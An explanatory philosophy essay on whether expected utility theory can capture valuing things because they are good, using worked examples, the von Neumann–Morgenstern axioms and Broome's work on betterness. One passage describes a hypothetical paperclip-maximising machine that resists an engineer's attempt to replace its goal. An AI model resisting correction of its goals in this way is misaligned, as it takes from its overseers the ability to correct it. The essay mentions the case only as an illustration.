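# Can expected utility theory represent values held because their objects are good?

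## Expected utility, and the difference between desiring and valuing

Expected utility theory describes how a rational agent chooses when she cannot be sure what her choice will bring about. Each possible result of an act has a probability, which measures how likely she thinks it is, and a utility, which measures how much she wants it. She should choose the act with the highest average utility, weighting each result by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is choosing good means to whatever ends one has.

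Philosophers disagree about how much of an agent's mind a utility function can capture. People want things, but they also care about some things, such as a friendship, a piece of music or a species of bird, because they think them good. Critics say that a utility function represents the wanting but not the thought that the thing is worth wanting. Some defenders answer that an agent who maximises utility already pursues things in the world because of what those things are like. Others answer that utility can measure goodness itself. To judge between these views, one needs to know the claims of expected utility theory, which are weaker than its vocabulary suggests.

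### Preferences, prospects and utilities

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described as fully as the decision requires. Outcomes are states of the world, even where ordinary speech mentions only an object. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give the example of someone who wants tea. She wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe would not satisfy her. A prospect, or lottery, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome or prospect above another. Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice.

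A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher probability-weighted average. Take Ines, who can spend her savings in one of two ways. She can give them to protect an old forest, which then survives with probability 0.6. Or she can take a holiday, and the forest then survives with probability 0.2. These probabilities are her credences, that is, her degrees of belief. The forest's survival has a utility of 100 for her and the holiday a utility of 30, and each adds the same amount whether or not she gets the other. (The theory does not require utilities to add up like this. It keeps the sums easy.)

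| Outcome | Utility | Probability if she gives | Probability if she takes the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest survives, holiday | 130 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Forest survives, no holiday | 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Forest lost, holiday | 30 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Forest lost, no holiday | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Giving scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 and the holiday scores 0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 30 = 50, so Ines gives. Her money raises the forest's chances by 0.4, which is worth 40 to her, and she gives up a holiday worth 30. If it raised them by only 0.25, she would go on holiday.

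Ines's ranking of the four outcomes does not determine the numbers 100 and 30. The numbers 130, 100, 90 and 0 preserve the same order, but with them the holiday scores 98 and wins. We also need to know how far apart the outcomes lie. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring this through preferences between gambles. Suppose Ines can choose between the holiday for certain, with the forest lost, and a lottery that saves the forest with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her with neither. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.3, the holiday's utility is three tenths of the way from the utility of having neither to that of saving the forest.

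### The axioms and the theorem

This procedure takes for granted that Ines evaluates lotteries by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed the assumption. They asked what her preferences among lotteries must be like for suitable numbers to exist at all, and found that four conditions, their axioms, are enough:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
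- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she still does so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third prospect.

Each axiom has critics. The usual defence of Transitivity is that a person who violates it will pay for a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with and less money. People risk death by crossing the street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which supports Continuity in a case where it looks wrong, with death as one outcome and a gain of ten dollars as another. Independence and Completeness are harder to defend. But the dispute about goodness remains even if we accept all four axioms, so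 suppose that Ines's preferences obey them.

A representation theorem is a proof that any ranking obeying certain axioms has a utility function that describes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, where the expected utility of a lottery *L* with outcomes *O*₁, …, *O*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ is

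EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*O*ₙ).

In outline, the proof starts by assigning 1 to the outcome she ranks highest and 0 to the outcome she ranks lowest. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that she likes exactly as much. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence lets one replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how she ranks the lottery. The laws of probability then reduce any lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

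For Ines, the best outcome is having both the forest and the holiday, and the worst is having neither. The forest alone is equivalent to a 10-in-13 chance of having both, and the holiday alone to a 3-in-13 chance. Giving is therefore equivalent to a 6-in-13 chance of having both, and taking the holiday to a 5-in-13 chance. Multiplying these last two probabilities by 130 gives the earlier scores of 60 and 50.

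The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary, because the axioms don't fix the function's zero or unit. If *u* describes an agent, then so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. If we double all of Ines's utilities and add ten, the option of giving scores 130 and the alternative 110, so her choice is the same as before. The ratios between differences in utility also stay the same. On every permissible scale, the step from the holiday alone to the forest alone is 7/3 as large as the step from nothing to the holiday. But the ratios between the utilities themselves can change, so whether the forest is "worth more than three times as much" as the holiday depends on the scale. The forest and the holiday score 100 and 30 on the original scale, but 210 and 70 on the new one, where the ratio is exactly three.

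Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two agents with the same preferences over every lottery have the same utility function, even if the options range from torture to bliss for one of them and are all about equally dull for the other.

So the theorem establishes little about Ines's mind. She need not calculate anything. The numbers summarise how she ranks prospects, and the proof holds whatever led her to that ranking.

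### Two meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" suggests something more substantial than an index of preference because of its history. In *Utility*, Broome (1999) traces the word from plain usefulness to Jeremy Bentham, who used it to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. Later economists used the word for the good produced rather than the tendency to produce it, so a person's utility came to mean her own good. In decision theory, the standard meaning of "utility" is now an index of preference, which represents how high an outcome stands in the agent's ranking, whether or not the outcome does her any good.

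Bentham and John Stuart Mill had some excuse for not separating the two senses of "utility". Both were drawn to the views that pleasure is the only good and that people are ultimately moved by their own pleasure. Someone who accepts both views does not need separate words for what is good and what moves people. But the second view is a claim about human psychology, and, as Schwarz remarks, careless use of a word cannot make it true. A soldier might choose a painful death to save her comrades, and on the preference reading, her utility for that outcome is high.

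The two readings can lead to opposite choices for Ines. Suppose she will never visit the forest or hear what became of it. Its survival then brings her no pleasure or other benefit that she could notice. If utility measures her benefit, giving scores 0 and the holiday scores 30. If utility is an index of her preferences, giving still scores higher, 60 to 50.

An economist might instead try to close the gap by holding that whatever Ines prefers is better for her because she prefers it. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, calls this the preference-satisfaction theory and thinks it is obviously false. He prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly twice a day to a quick swish because he believes thorough brushing keeps them healthy, but his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, what he prefers is worse for him. The example does not refute a refined version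 of the theory, on which the better option is the one a person would prefer if she were well informed. Broome admits that this version is nearer the truth, though he finds other faults in it.

The critics have in mind what is good simpliciter, as in "it is good that you came", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) separates from what is good for someone, such as Ines. A person who gives to save a forest that she will never see presumably thinks that its survival is good simpliciter. There are therefore three separate rankings: what Ines prefers, what is good for Ines, and what is good simpliciter. The theorem concerns the first, although Broome also applies the same formal theory to the structure of good.

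### Desiring, valuing and grounds

This report follows the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. One can desire something in this sense without thinking it good. One can also have the disposition without acting on it, as when someone wants a mango but doesn't go out to the shop. Utility, as an index of preference, covers desire in this broad sense, so it combines cravings, moral commitments, fear, love and the wish to be a certain kind of person into one number.

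Valuing something is caring about it because one takes it to merit the care. A person can desire something without valuing it. In an example from *Free Agency* (Watson 1975), a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he sees nothing in favour of doing it. It is also possible to value something without being disposed to bring it about. A man who treasures his late grandmother's honesty admires it, believes that it deserves his admiration, and is hurt when a cousin sneers at it. He no doubt has related desires, such as wanting the cousin to stop, but his valuing of her honesty is not a disposition to produce it, since he cannot bring it about.

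Not everyone would accept that desiring and valuing can separate in this way. Socrates perhaps held that to want something is to think it good, and on that view the squash player's case would be impossible. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie have each defended a subtler version, on which to want something is for it to *appear* good. Appearances can persist against one's judgment, so the blow can look good to the squash player even though he believes it is not. Animals are harder for this version to explain. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it is hard to believe that anything appears good to the rat. This is a reason to start with the thin notion of desire and to argue for any link with goodness rather than assume it.

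In the definition of valuing, "because" refers to the ground of an attitude, which is what justifies it. The ground is distinct from what the attitude is about and from what caused it. Ines's attitude is about the forest's survival. Its cause may be that an aunt took her walking there when she was six. Its ground, as she sees it, might be that the trees are eight hundred years old and that many creatures live among them. If someone asked Ines why the forest matters, mentioning her aunt would not answer the question, even though she might never have cared about the forest without her.

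A ground is also different from a further end. People often want one thing because it leads to another, as when they want a hammer to hang up a picture. Schwarz calls such desires derived and contrasts them with basic ones, such as the desire to be rid of a headache. Utility theory handles derived desires well. It explains Ines's wish to give by her wish that the forest survive and her credence that the money will help. The hard case is her wish that the forest survive, if that wish is basic. When she says she has this wish because the forest is good, she is not naming a further result that she hopes its survival will bring.

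David Hume thought that basic desires have no justification of this kind. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". Expected utility theory fits this view because it allows any set of credences to be combined with any utilities for fully described outcomes. Watson contrasts Hume with Plato in the same terms. On Hume's view, reason works out the probabilities and expected utilities, while on Plato's it also helps determine the utilities of the outcomes.

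The critics' complaint depends partly on an old question, whether we want things because they are good or call them good because we want them. R. B. Perry, whom Watson names as an opponent, gave the second answer. He held that anything someone takes an interest in has value because they take an interest in it. If Perry is right, the complaint loses most of its force, because there is no goodness prior to desire that a utility function could fail to represent. If the first answer is right, Ines's preference is a response to the forest's goodness, and may be apt or mistaken. A third family of views, fitting-attitude accounts, explains being good as being *correctly* desired. These views tie goodness to desire, as Perry does, but allow that desires can be mistaken. On such an account, the squash player's desire does not make the blow good, and Ines can still ask whether the forest is worth what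 she gives up for it.

### Object, ground and attitude

Can a utility function represent the fact that Ines cares about the forest because it is good? People who argue about this often have three separate questions in mind, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the others.

One question is whether a utility function can be about things other than the agent's own desires. If it can, the 100 may be assigned to a state of the forest, and "maximising utility" just describes how Ines pursues that state and others. A tempting alternative is that anyone who maximises utility must be after utility itself, or the satisfaction of getting what she wants, so that the 100 is assigned to a state of Ines and the forest is only her means to it.

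Even if the 100 does belong to the forest, it is a further question whether the function can reflect that Ines wants the forest to survive because its survival is good. Compare her with Tomás, who has the same preferences over every lottery in the example. He regards his wish to save the forest as a quirk, like a tune stuck in his head, and does not think the forest merits anything. By the theorem, the two have the same utility function. Unless the numbers can be tied to beliefs about what is good, the difference between Ines and Tomás has to go into some other part of the description.

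Finally, even if Ines's utilities matched her beliefs about goodness perfectly, they would still only rank outcomes, and it is not obvious that a ranking can express the attitude of valuing. Philip Pettit distinguishes values we should promote from values we should respond to in some other way. Ines may feel awe among the trees, grieve if they burn, and think it shabby to carve her name into a tree, even one that will be felled tomorrow. One could perhaps include some of this in the outcomes, by counting "the forest survives and nobody has defaced it" as a separate outcome with its own utility. But it is much less clear that her grief is a preference for anything.

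## Whether a utility maximiser cares about the world or about its own desires

Ines's utilities record what she wants. Defenders of expected utility theory argue that these utilities are about the forest, not about the satisfaction of getting what she wants.

Their argument has two premises. The first is that utility attaches to outcomes, which are states of the world. Ines assigns 100 to the forest's survival, not to her wish that it survive. The second is that she ranks acts by what they lead to. To compare giving with the holiday, she needs to know how likely the forest is to survive in each case and what else she would gain or lose. She does not also need to know that she wants the forest to survive, so her desire need not be among her reasons. If someone asks why she is giving, she can answer by citing the forest and the odds.

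The argument shows only that a utility maximiser can care about the rest of the world. An outcome can also include facts about Ines herself, so someone who cared only about her own moods could maximise expected utility too.

Ines's desire must still play some part in her decision, since she would not give without it. In "Backgrounding Desire" (1990), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith say that a desire is in the background of a decision if it is part of what explains the decision. It is in the foreground if the agent also believes that she has the desire, and counts the fact that an option would satisfy it as a reason to choose that option. They hold that desire is always in the background but often not in the foreground. Ines's care for the forest explains why she gives, but she doesn't have to think about that care when deciding. A smoker who packs nicotine gum for a long flight, by contrast,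 takes into account a craving he expects to have.

### Utility, expected utility and the egoist

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, sketches the two premises as a computer program. The program has four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a function from outcomes to utilities, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. The man assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. She lives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't, so these are also the expected utilities of the two actions. Penicillin does not appear in the utility function. If he came to believe that it causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, although his utilities would be the same.

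In this program, utility and expected utility are different types of quantity, even though both are real numbers. Outcomes have utilities, and actions have expected utilities.

Yudkowsky uses the distinction against an egoist, who claims that people care only about their own states of mind. On this view, a mother helps her son because believing that he is well makes her happy. But suppose she dies pushing him out of the way of a truck. The egoist replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky calls this a type error. The egoist first claimed that the outcomes with utility are those in which the mother is happy, but now claims only that her action had the highest expected utility. That is true of every utility maximiser, whatever she cares about, so it can't show that the mother cares only about her state of mind.

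This blocks the egoist's retreat, but it doesn't refute egoism, because an egoist can make his case about outcomes from the start. A reader who commented on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* argued that the mother expects never to recover from the grief and guilt if her son dies, and would rather have no state of mind than that one. This account makes no type error, and it might even be true of some people. To find out, we need a choice in which the mother can avoid the grief and guilt without saving her son. Suppose she could stay on the pavement and take a drug that makes her forget she ever had a son. If only her state of mind mattered to her, she should prefer the drug to stepping in front of the truck, and it is hard to believe that many parents would.

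Egoism also gains some plausibility from an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". In one sense, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, so Ines's desire can be satisfied by a forest that is still standing long after she has lost touch with it. In another sense, satisfaction is a feeling. Theories about reasons invite a similar confusion. Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that subjectivists ground an agent's reasons in her desires, but this does not make them egoists. An agent may care about much besides her own interests, and she may even fail to care about those.

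### The stamp collector

Another argument that agents pursue only their own states starts from the fact that an agent can act only on its own picture of the world. Nate Soares, an artificial intelligence researcher, answered it with a story about a stamp-collecting robot. Whenever the robot has a choice of trinkets, it picks whichever will lead to it having the most stamps. Some philosophers discover that it works from a few sensors and a model of its surroundings. They conclude that it can't be pursuing stamps, because the stamps are outside its head, and that it must be trying to raise the stamp counter in its memory.

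Someone then offers either to give the robot one stamp or to give it none and add ten to the counter. The robot takes the stamp, even when the addition to the counter is astronomically large. The philosophers try to save their theory by supposing that the robot gets an inner reward for refusing to have the counter altered. When that fails too, they suppose there is yet another counter.

One of their mistakes is to think that the robot's program controls its own memory more directly than it controls the stamps. It can change the counter or the number of stamps only by acting, and in both cases it uses its model to predict what an act will do. Their other mistake is to think that the counter explains the robot's behaviour. If it is puzzling how a machine can pursue stamps, it is just as puzzling how it can pursue a high reading on a counter. An explanation would describe how the program works.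 It predicts how many stamps each available act would produce, and carries out the act with the highest prediction. The prediction is inside the robot, but it is about stamps. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the mother. She has to imagine her son alive in order to save him, and although the imagining happens in her head, it is about her son.

An engineer could build a robot that did maximise its counter. That robot would make the opposite choice and turn down the stamp. Pursuing something in the world therefore differs from pursuing one's own record of it, and offering an agent the right choice will reveal which it is pursuing.

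### Causes of preference and objects of preference

For Ines, the rival to the forest is her own caring rather than a number in memory. Her caring affects every comparison she makes, so it is easy to mistake it for one of the things she is comparing. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains the mistake with a person whose tastes change with age. She has preferences about the amounts of comfort *c* and excitement *e* in her life, and she cares more about comfort as she gets older. If *t* is her age, this function represents her preferences:

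U(*c*, *e*; *t*) = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

The variables before the semicolon are objects of preference. If a change in comfort or excitement raises U, she prefers the change. Her age comes after the semicolon because it is a cause of her preferences. A change in age can also raise U, but this doesn't mean that she likes getting older. Dividing the function by *t*/100 gives another one:

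V(*c*, *e*; *t*) = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*.

At any given age, U and V rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way, so they represent the same preferences. Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Between the ages of 40 and 60, U rises from about 3.85 to 3.93 (using natural logarithms), while V falls from about 9.63 to 6.55. Neither function contains any information about how she feels about her age. If changes in utility did show this, U would imply that she welcomes ageing and V that she dreads it.

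A cause of preference can also be an object of preference, which Broome compares to one person holding two offices. Someone might have views about growing old, and Ines might want to be the sort of person who cares about forests. But the fact that her caring shapes her other preferences does not imply that she has this one.

Broome's opponents were economists who hoped to compare different people's wellbeing. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed taking whatever makes two people's preferences differ and including it in the things they have preferences about. Everyone would then have the same preferences over these enlarged alternatives. Broome offers himself as a counterexample. He prefers being an academic with an academic's values and pay to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values and pay, because an academic has a slight chance of adding something worthwhile to knowledge.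 He knows that as a financial adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now, but he judges both lives by the values he has now.

### The pill test

Now suppose someone offers Ines a free pill that would end her care for the forest and leave her content with the holiday. If she takes it, she will go on holiday, and the forest will survive with probability 0.2. She can evaluate this prospect by the utilities she has now or by how well the world would match her desires. The following table gives both scores for each of her options. For the second score, we count her desires for the forest and the holiday equally.

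| Option | Expected utility, by her present utilities | Expected share of her desires satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Give, no pill | 60 | 0.3 |
| Holiday, no pill | 50 | 0.6 |
| Pill, then holiday | 50 | 1.0 |

By Ines's present utilities, taking the pill has the same utility as taking the holiday without it, because the forest and the holiday turn out the same either way. Her indifference after taking the pill would not protect the trees. Giving has a higher utility, 60, so she refuses the pill.

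An agent who maximised the share of her desires that are satisfied would accept the pill, because for her getting rid of a desire is as good as satisfying it. Without the pill, her best option is the holiday, which is certain to satisfy one desire and has a 0.2 probability of satisfying the other, for an average of 0.6. With the pill, her one remaining desire is certain to be satisfied, so she scores 1.0. Weighting the desires by strength lowers her best score without the pill to about 0.46, but the pill still scores 1.0.

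Ines can't justify taking the pill by arguing that it would give her a *higher utility*. Suppose that afterwards she assigns 30 to the holiday and 0 to the forest. The holiday's 30 looks worse than the 60 she expects from giving now, but we could multiply all her later utilities by ten without changing her later preferences, and the holiday would then score 300. Broome's point explains why neither comparison means anything. The pill changes a cause of her preferences, and each utility function ranks prospects only for Ines while she has it. If she judges the pill by a utility function at all, it has to be the one she has when she decides. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a parallel result for an artificial agent that can rewrite its own utility function.

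Ines's refusal depends on what her outcomes include. If she also gave a utility of 15 to freedom from worry about the forest, taking the pill would have an expected utility of 65, and she would take it. A utility maximiser is free to trade some of the forest's chances for her own peace of mind in this way. Ines's concern for the forest matters in the calculation only because it leads her to give. If she had already given the money, and nothing she did later could affect the trees, the pill would leave the forest's chances at 0.6. She would then be indifferent about taking it, unless her utilities covered her own attitudes.

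### Values that depend on desire

Some things are worth having only if one wants them. Suppose Ines likes only pistachio ice cream, but the kiosk has only vanilla left. Eating a flavour she wants has a utility of 5 for her, and eating one she doesn't want has a utility of 0. A pill would replace her taste for pistachio with a taste for vanilla, raising the utility she can expect from the ice cream from 0 to 5. She takes the pill, and there is nothing odd about her choice.

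One utility function can hold both kinds of value, provided the outcomes specify what Ines will want as well as what will happen:

| What happens | Utility if she wants it at the time | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| The forest survives | 100 | 100 |
| She eats vanilla ice cream | 5 | 0 |

We can tell which kind of value something has by keeping the thing fixed, changing only whether she wants it, and seeing whether the utility changes. In Broome's terms, her future taste for vanilla comes before the semicolon, among the objects she is evaluating, while her present care for the forest comes after it. Her two decisions about pills are consistent because she judges both by her present utilities, which take account of her future wants when she is valuing ice cream but not when she is valuing the forest.

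Some philosophers doubt that a desire is a reason even in matters of taste. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, attributes to Jonathan Dancy the view that desiring something is never itself a normative reason (a consideration that counts in favour of acting). Someone who agrees with Dancy could say that Ines's reason for eating the ice cream is that she will enjoy it, and that wanting it matters only because people tend to enjoy what they want. We could then assign the 5 to her enjoyment, but the 5 would still depend on her state of mind in a way that the forest's 100 does not.

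### Paperclips and blades of grass

So a utility function can represent someone who cares about the forest itself and not about satisfying her own desires. But an agent can pass the pill test without thinking that anything is good. A machine might assign one unit of utility to each paperclip in existence. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps this goal, and none if an engineer replaces the goal with one that is easier to achieve. Its present utility function ranks the replacement a million units lower, so it resists. Its utilities are about paperclips, just as Ines's are about the forest, but nothing in this description implies that it thinks paperclips are good.

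The same is true of human beings with strange aims. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on lawns and in park squares. We can change the example so that he wants someone to count the grass, whether or not he enjoys it. He would refuse a pill that would make him content to leave the grass uncounted, but he needn't think that knowing the total has any value.

A defender might answer that people who regard a wish as a quirk would usually be glad to lose it. Someone with a tune stuck in his head does not mind whether it ends because he has heard it through or because he has forgotten it. This suggests that such wishes are like the taste for vanilla, and the pill test probably does separate them from Ines's concern in many cases. But Tomás, who regards his wish to save the forest as a quirk, has the same preferences as Ines over every lottery in the example.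 The pill gives him the same prospect as the holiday, so he scores it at 50 and refuses it too. His case may be unusual, but the axioms allow it.

The critics conclude that the defenders' argument establishes what the attitude is about but not what grounds it. Subjectivism, as Chappell describes it, shows how the two can differ. A subjectivist can accept that Ines's desire is wholly about the forest, but say that she has a reason to protect it only because she has the desire. An opponent of subjectivism can agree about what Ines wants, and assign the same utilities, but say that the forest gives her a reason to want it.

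Defenders can reply that no further ground is needed. Another comment on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* argues for this by comparing terminal values, Yudkowsky's term for the things one wants for their own sake, to axioms. If someone had a basis for wanting a particular future, we could ask which quality of that future appeals to her, and that quality would become her new terminal value. Ines might say that she wants the forest to survive because its trees are eight hundred years old. Then we should assign the 100 to the survival of trees of that age, and perhaps only 20 to the survival of a young plantation. If she can say what appeals to her about old trees, we can revise the utilities again. She must eventually run out of answers, and the utility function will then contain everything she mentioned. On this view, saying that the forest is good adds nothing that she could pursue.

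The regress argument works only if every answer to "why do you want that?" names something else the person wants, and critics deny that every answer does. When Ines mentions the age of the trees, she may be explaining why the forest merits her care rather than reporting a more general desire for old things. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the view behind the argument, Hume's view that basic desires have no justification. In an interview, Parfit (1995) says that this view has become dominant in much of philosophy and economics, and that he sees no reason to accept it. He argues that if it were true, discoveries in metaphysics, such as that time does not really pass, could not matter to our attitudes in the way he thinks they do. A Humean can accept that consequence, so Parfit is describing the disagreement more than refuting Hume.

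The defenders still have to explain the difference between Ines and the man who wants the grass counted. It is not enough to point out that her preference is about trees rather than her own desires, since his is also about something in the world. They can say that there is no difference, and that each simply has a basic preference that the other lacks. This is consistent, but it implies that Ines's sense of responding to something in the forest does not set her preference apart from his. Or they can look for a difference that does not involve goodness, such as how well a preference fits with the person's other aims or survives reflection. They would then have to show that an obsession could not pass the same test.

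The critics must show that believing something to be good makes a difference that a model of a rational agent should include. Suppose an argument persuades Ines that great age gives a tree no merit at all. Her beliefs about the forest's trees, its animals and its chances of survival stay the same, but she stops caring about it, and her utility for its survival falls from 100 to 10. The pill could have produced the same fall. In both cases, the theory as described so far represents the change as one utility function before and another after. The critics want to say that the argument gave her a reason to change her preference and that the pill would not have. To support this claim, they need to explain how a belief about what is good can bear on a utility.

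## Utility as a measure of goodness instead of preference

If utility measured goodness, a belief about what is good could bear directly on a utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this, because it applies to any ranking that obeys its axioms, not only a person's preferences. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) applies the techniques that economists developed for preferences to the structure of good. He replaces "Ines prefers A to B" with "A is better than B" or "A is better for Ines than B". Each statement expresses a betterness relation, which ranks prospects from better to worse. If a betterness relation obeys the axioms, some utility function gives the better of any two prospects the higher expected utility.

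Suppose we want to know whether it is better simpliciter that Ines gives her savings or that she goes on holiday. On this reading of utility, let the forest's survival be worth 100 and her holiday 10. Giving scores 60, as before, and the holiday scores 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 10 = 30. Ines's preferences don't affect these scores, which would be the same if the savings belonged to Tomás or to someone who hated trees. So the 100 now measures the goodness of the forest's survival, but it no longer describes anyone's state of mind. To describe what Ines values, we would have to add something about what she believes.

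The proposal concerns betterness, or which things are better than others, because a list of good things would not settle what to do. Comparisons also need no zero point, and the axioms do not supply one. Broome thinks philosophers go wrong when they forget to compare. For example, Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because all good and evil consists in sensation and the dead have none. But a sensible hedonist holds that one thing is *better* for you than another if it gives you a greater balance of good sensations over bad. Continuing to live would usually give you a greater balance than dying, so hedonism implies that death is usually bad for you.

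### Whether betterness obeys the axioms

One obvious strategy is to show that rational preferences obey the axioms, and then to match each betterness relation with the preferences of some rational person. Broome (1991) explores this strategy in *The Coherence of Good* and concludes that it cannot completely succeed. Another of his examples shows how far rational preferences can depart from what is good. The farmers in a valley know that the river will soon flood and destroy the farms on one side. Engineering works would prevent the flood and leave every farmer modestly prosperous, which we can suppose is worth 10 to each. Without the works, half the farmers will be ruined (worth 0) and the other half will grow rich because their competitors have gone (worth 15). Every farmer optimistically thinks her own side has a 0.8 chance of escaping. She therefore expects 0.8 × 15 = 12 without the works,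 and prefers not to have them.

All the farmers therefore prefer the worse option. Without the works they will get 7.5 on average, and half of them will be ruined. Broome stresses that none of them need be irrational or badly informed, because the flood is a unique event with no objective probability. We also cannot say that doing without the works is better *for* each of them, because a single probability that the river goes right would have to be both above two thirds, for the farmers on the left to gain, and below one third, for those on the right to gain.

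So we need to defend the axioms for betterness itself. Transitivity is easier to defend for betterness than for preference. If one stone is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, then the first is heavier than the third. Every comparative seems to work this way, so "better" should too. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, deny that "better" works like "heavier". They think the considerations that matter when we compare A with B may differ from those that matter when we compare A with C.

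To see why goodness might satisfy Independence, suppose that a library would be better for a town than a car park, and compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives the town the library on heads and a bridge on tails. The second gives it the car park on heads and the same bridge on tails. The first gamble turns out better if the coin lands heads, and the two turn out the same if it lands tails. It is hard to see how the bridge could make the second gamble better, since the town will never get the bridge together with the library or the car park.

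The economist Peter Diamond objected that this reasoning can fail when fairness matters. Suppose Ana and Ben need the same medicine equally, and it would be equally good for either to get it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets it is no better than giving it to Ana, but the toss seems fairer. A defender of the axiom can count the unfairness as part of the outcome, provided that outcomes may be distinguished by whether they came about fairly.

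Another option is to replace Independence with something weaker. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) recommends Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of the theory, in which prospects are propositions, such as "the forest burns this year". Its averaging axiom requires only that, if two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true lies between them in the ranking. Suppose the forest's burning in summer has a probability of 0.03 and a utility of −50, and its burning in winter has a probability of 0.01 and a utility of −30. If the forest burns, the chance that it burns in summer is 0.75, so the utility of its burning is 0.75 × (−50) + 0.25 × (−30) = −45.

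This version does not require us to rank lotteries that could never take place, such as one where a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Its critics say it gives bad advice when an act is a sign of a good result but does nothing to cause it. Broome replies that this may be an objection to it as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of how good things are.

Continuity fails if some goods have absolute priority over others. Suppose that no concert hall, however fine, could make up for even a tiny risk to the forest. Then keeping the forest for certain, without a hall, is better than any gamble that might give us both but might lose the forest, so no probability of winning makes the gamble exactly as good as the forest alone. Broome's *Lessons from economics* gives a related example from the ethics of distribution. The leximin ordering ranks distributions of wellbeing by how well off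 the worst-off person is, and breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. This ordering is definite, but no assignment of numbers can represent it. Broome thinks that betterness relations satisfy the axioms "fairly well, though not perfectly", and probably better than people's actual preferences do.

### Amounts of good

Even if betterness obeys every axiom, its utility function might not measure how much good an outcome contains. Suppose utility is the square root of the amount of good. An outcome with 64 units of good then has a utility of 8, one with 16 units has a utility of 4, and one with none has a utility of 0. An even chance of 64 units or none has an expected utility of 4, so it is as good as 16 units for certain, even though its expected amount of good is 32 units.

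This is consistent, because the better prospect always has the higher expected utility, as the theorem requires. In this example, risk to good is itself bad, enough to cancel half the expected good. But the utilities are a misleading guide to amounts of good. The steps from 0 to 16 units and from 16 to 64 units each add 4 to the utility, although the second adds three times as much good.

Broome calls the assumption that rules out such cases Bernoulli's hypothesis. On this hypothesis, utility is *a* × *w* + *b*, where *w* is the amount of good, *a* is a positive number and *b* is any number. Utility then measures good as a thermometer measures temperature, with an arbitrary zero and unit. The hypothesis also implies risk neutrality about good, so an even chance of 64 units of good or none is exactly as good as 32 units for certain.

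The name comes from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected payment is infinite, but nobody sensible would give everything she owns to play. Bernoulli's solution was to average the benefit the money brings instead of the money itself. He saw that people need not be risk-neutral about money, but he assumed risk neutrality about benefit.

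The assumption stayed with expected utility theory for two centuries, and Broome says it helped bring the theory into disrepute among economists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then showed that the theory does not need it. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that their theorem gives the utility scale no special ethical standing. We could square all the utilities and describe the same choices as maximising the expected *square root* of the new numbers. In the example, we could replace the utilities 0, 4 and 8 with 0, 16 and 64 without changing the ranking of any prospect. The old numbers are more convenient because we can simply average them, but this doesn't show that they measure good.

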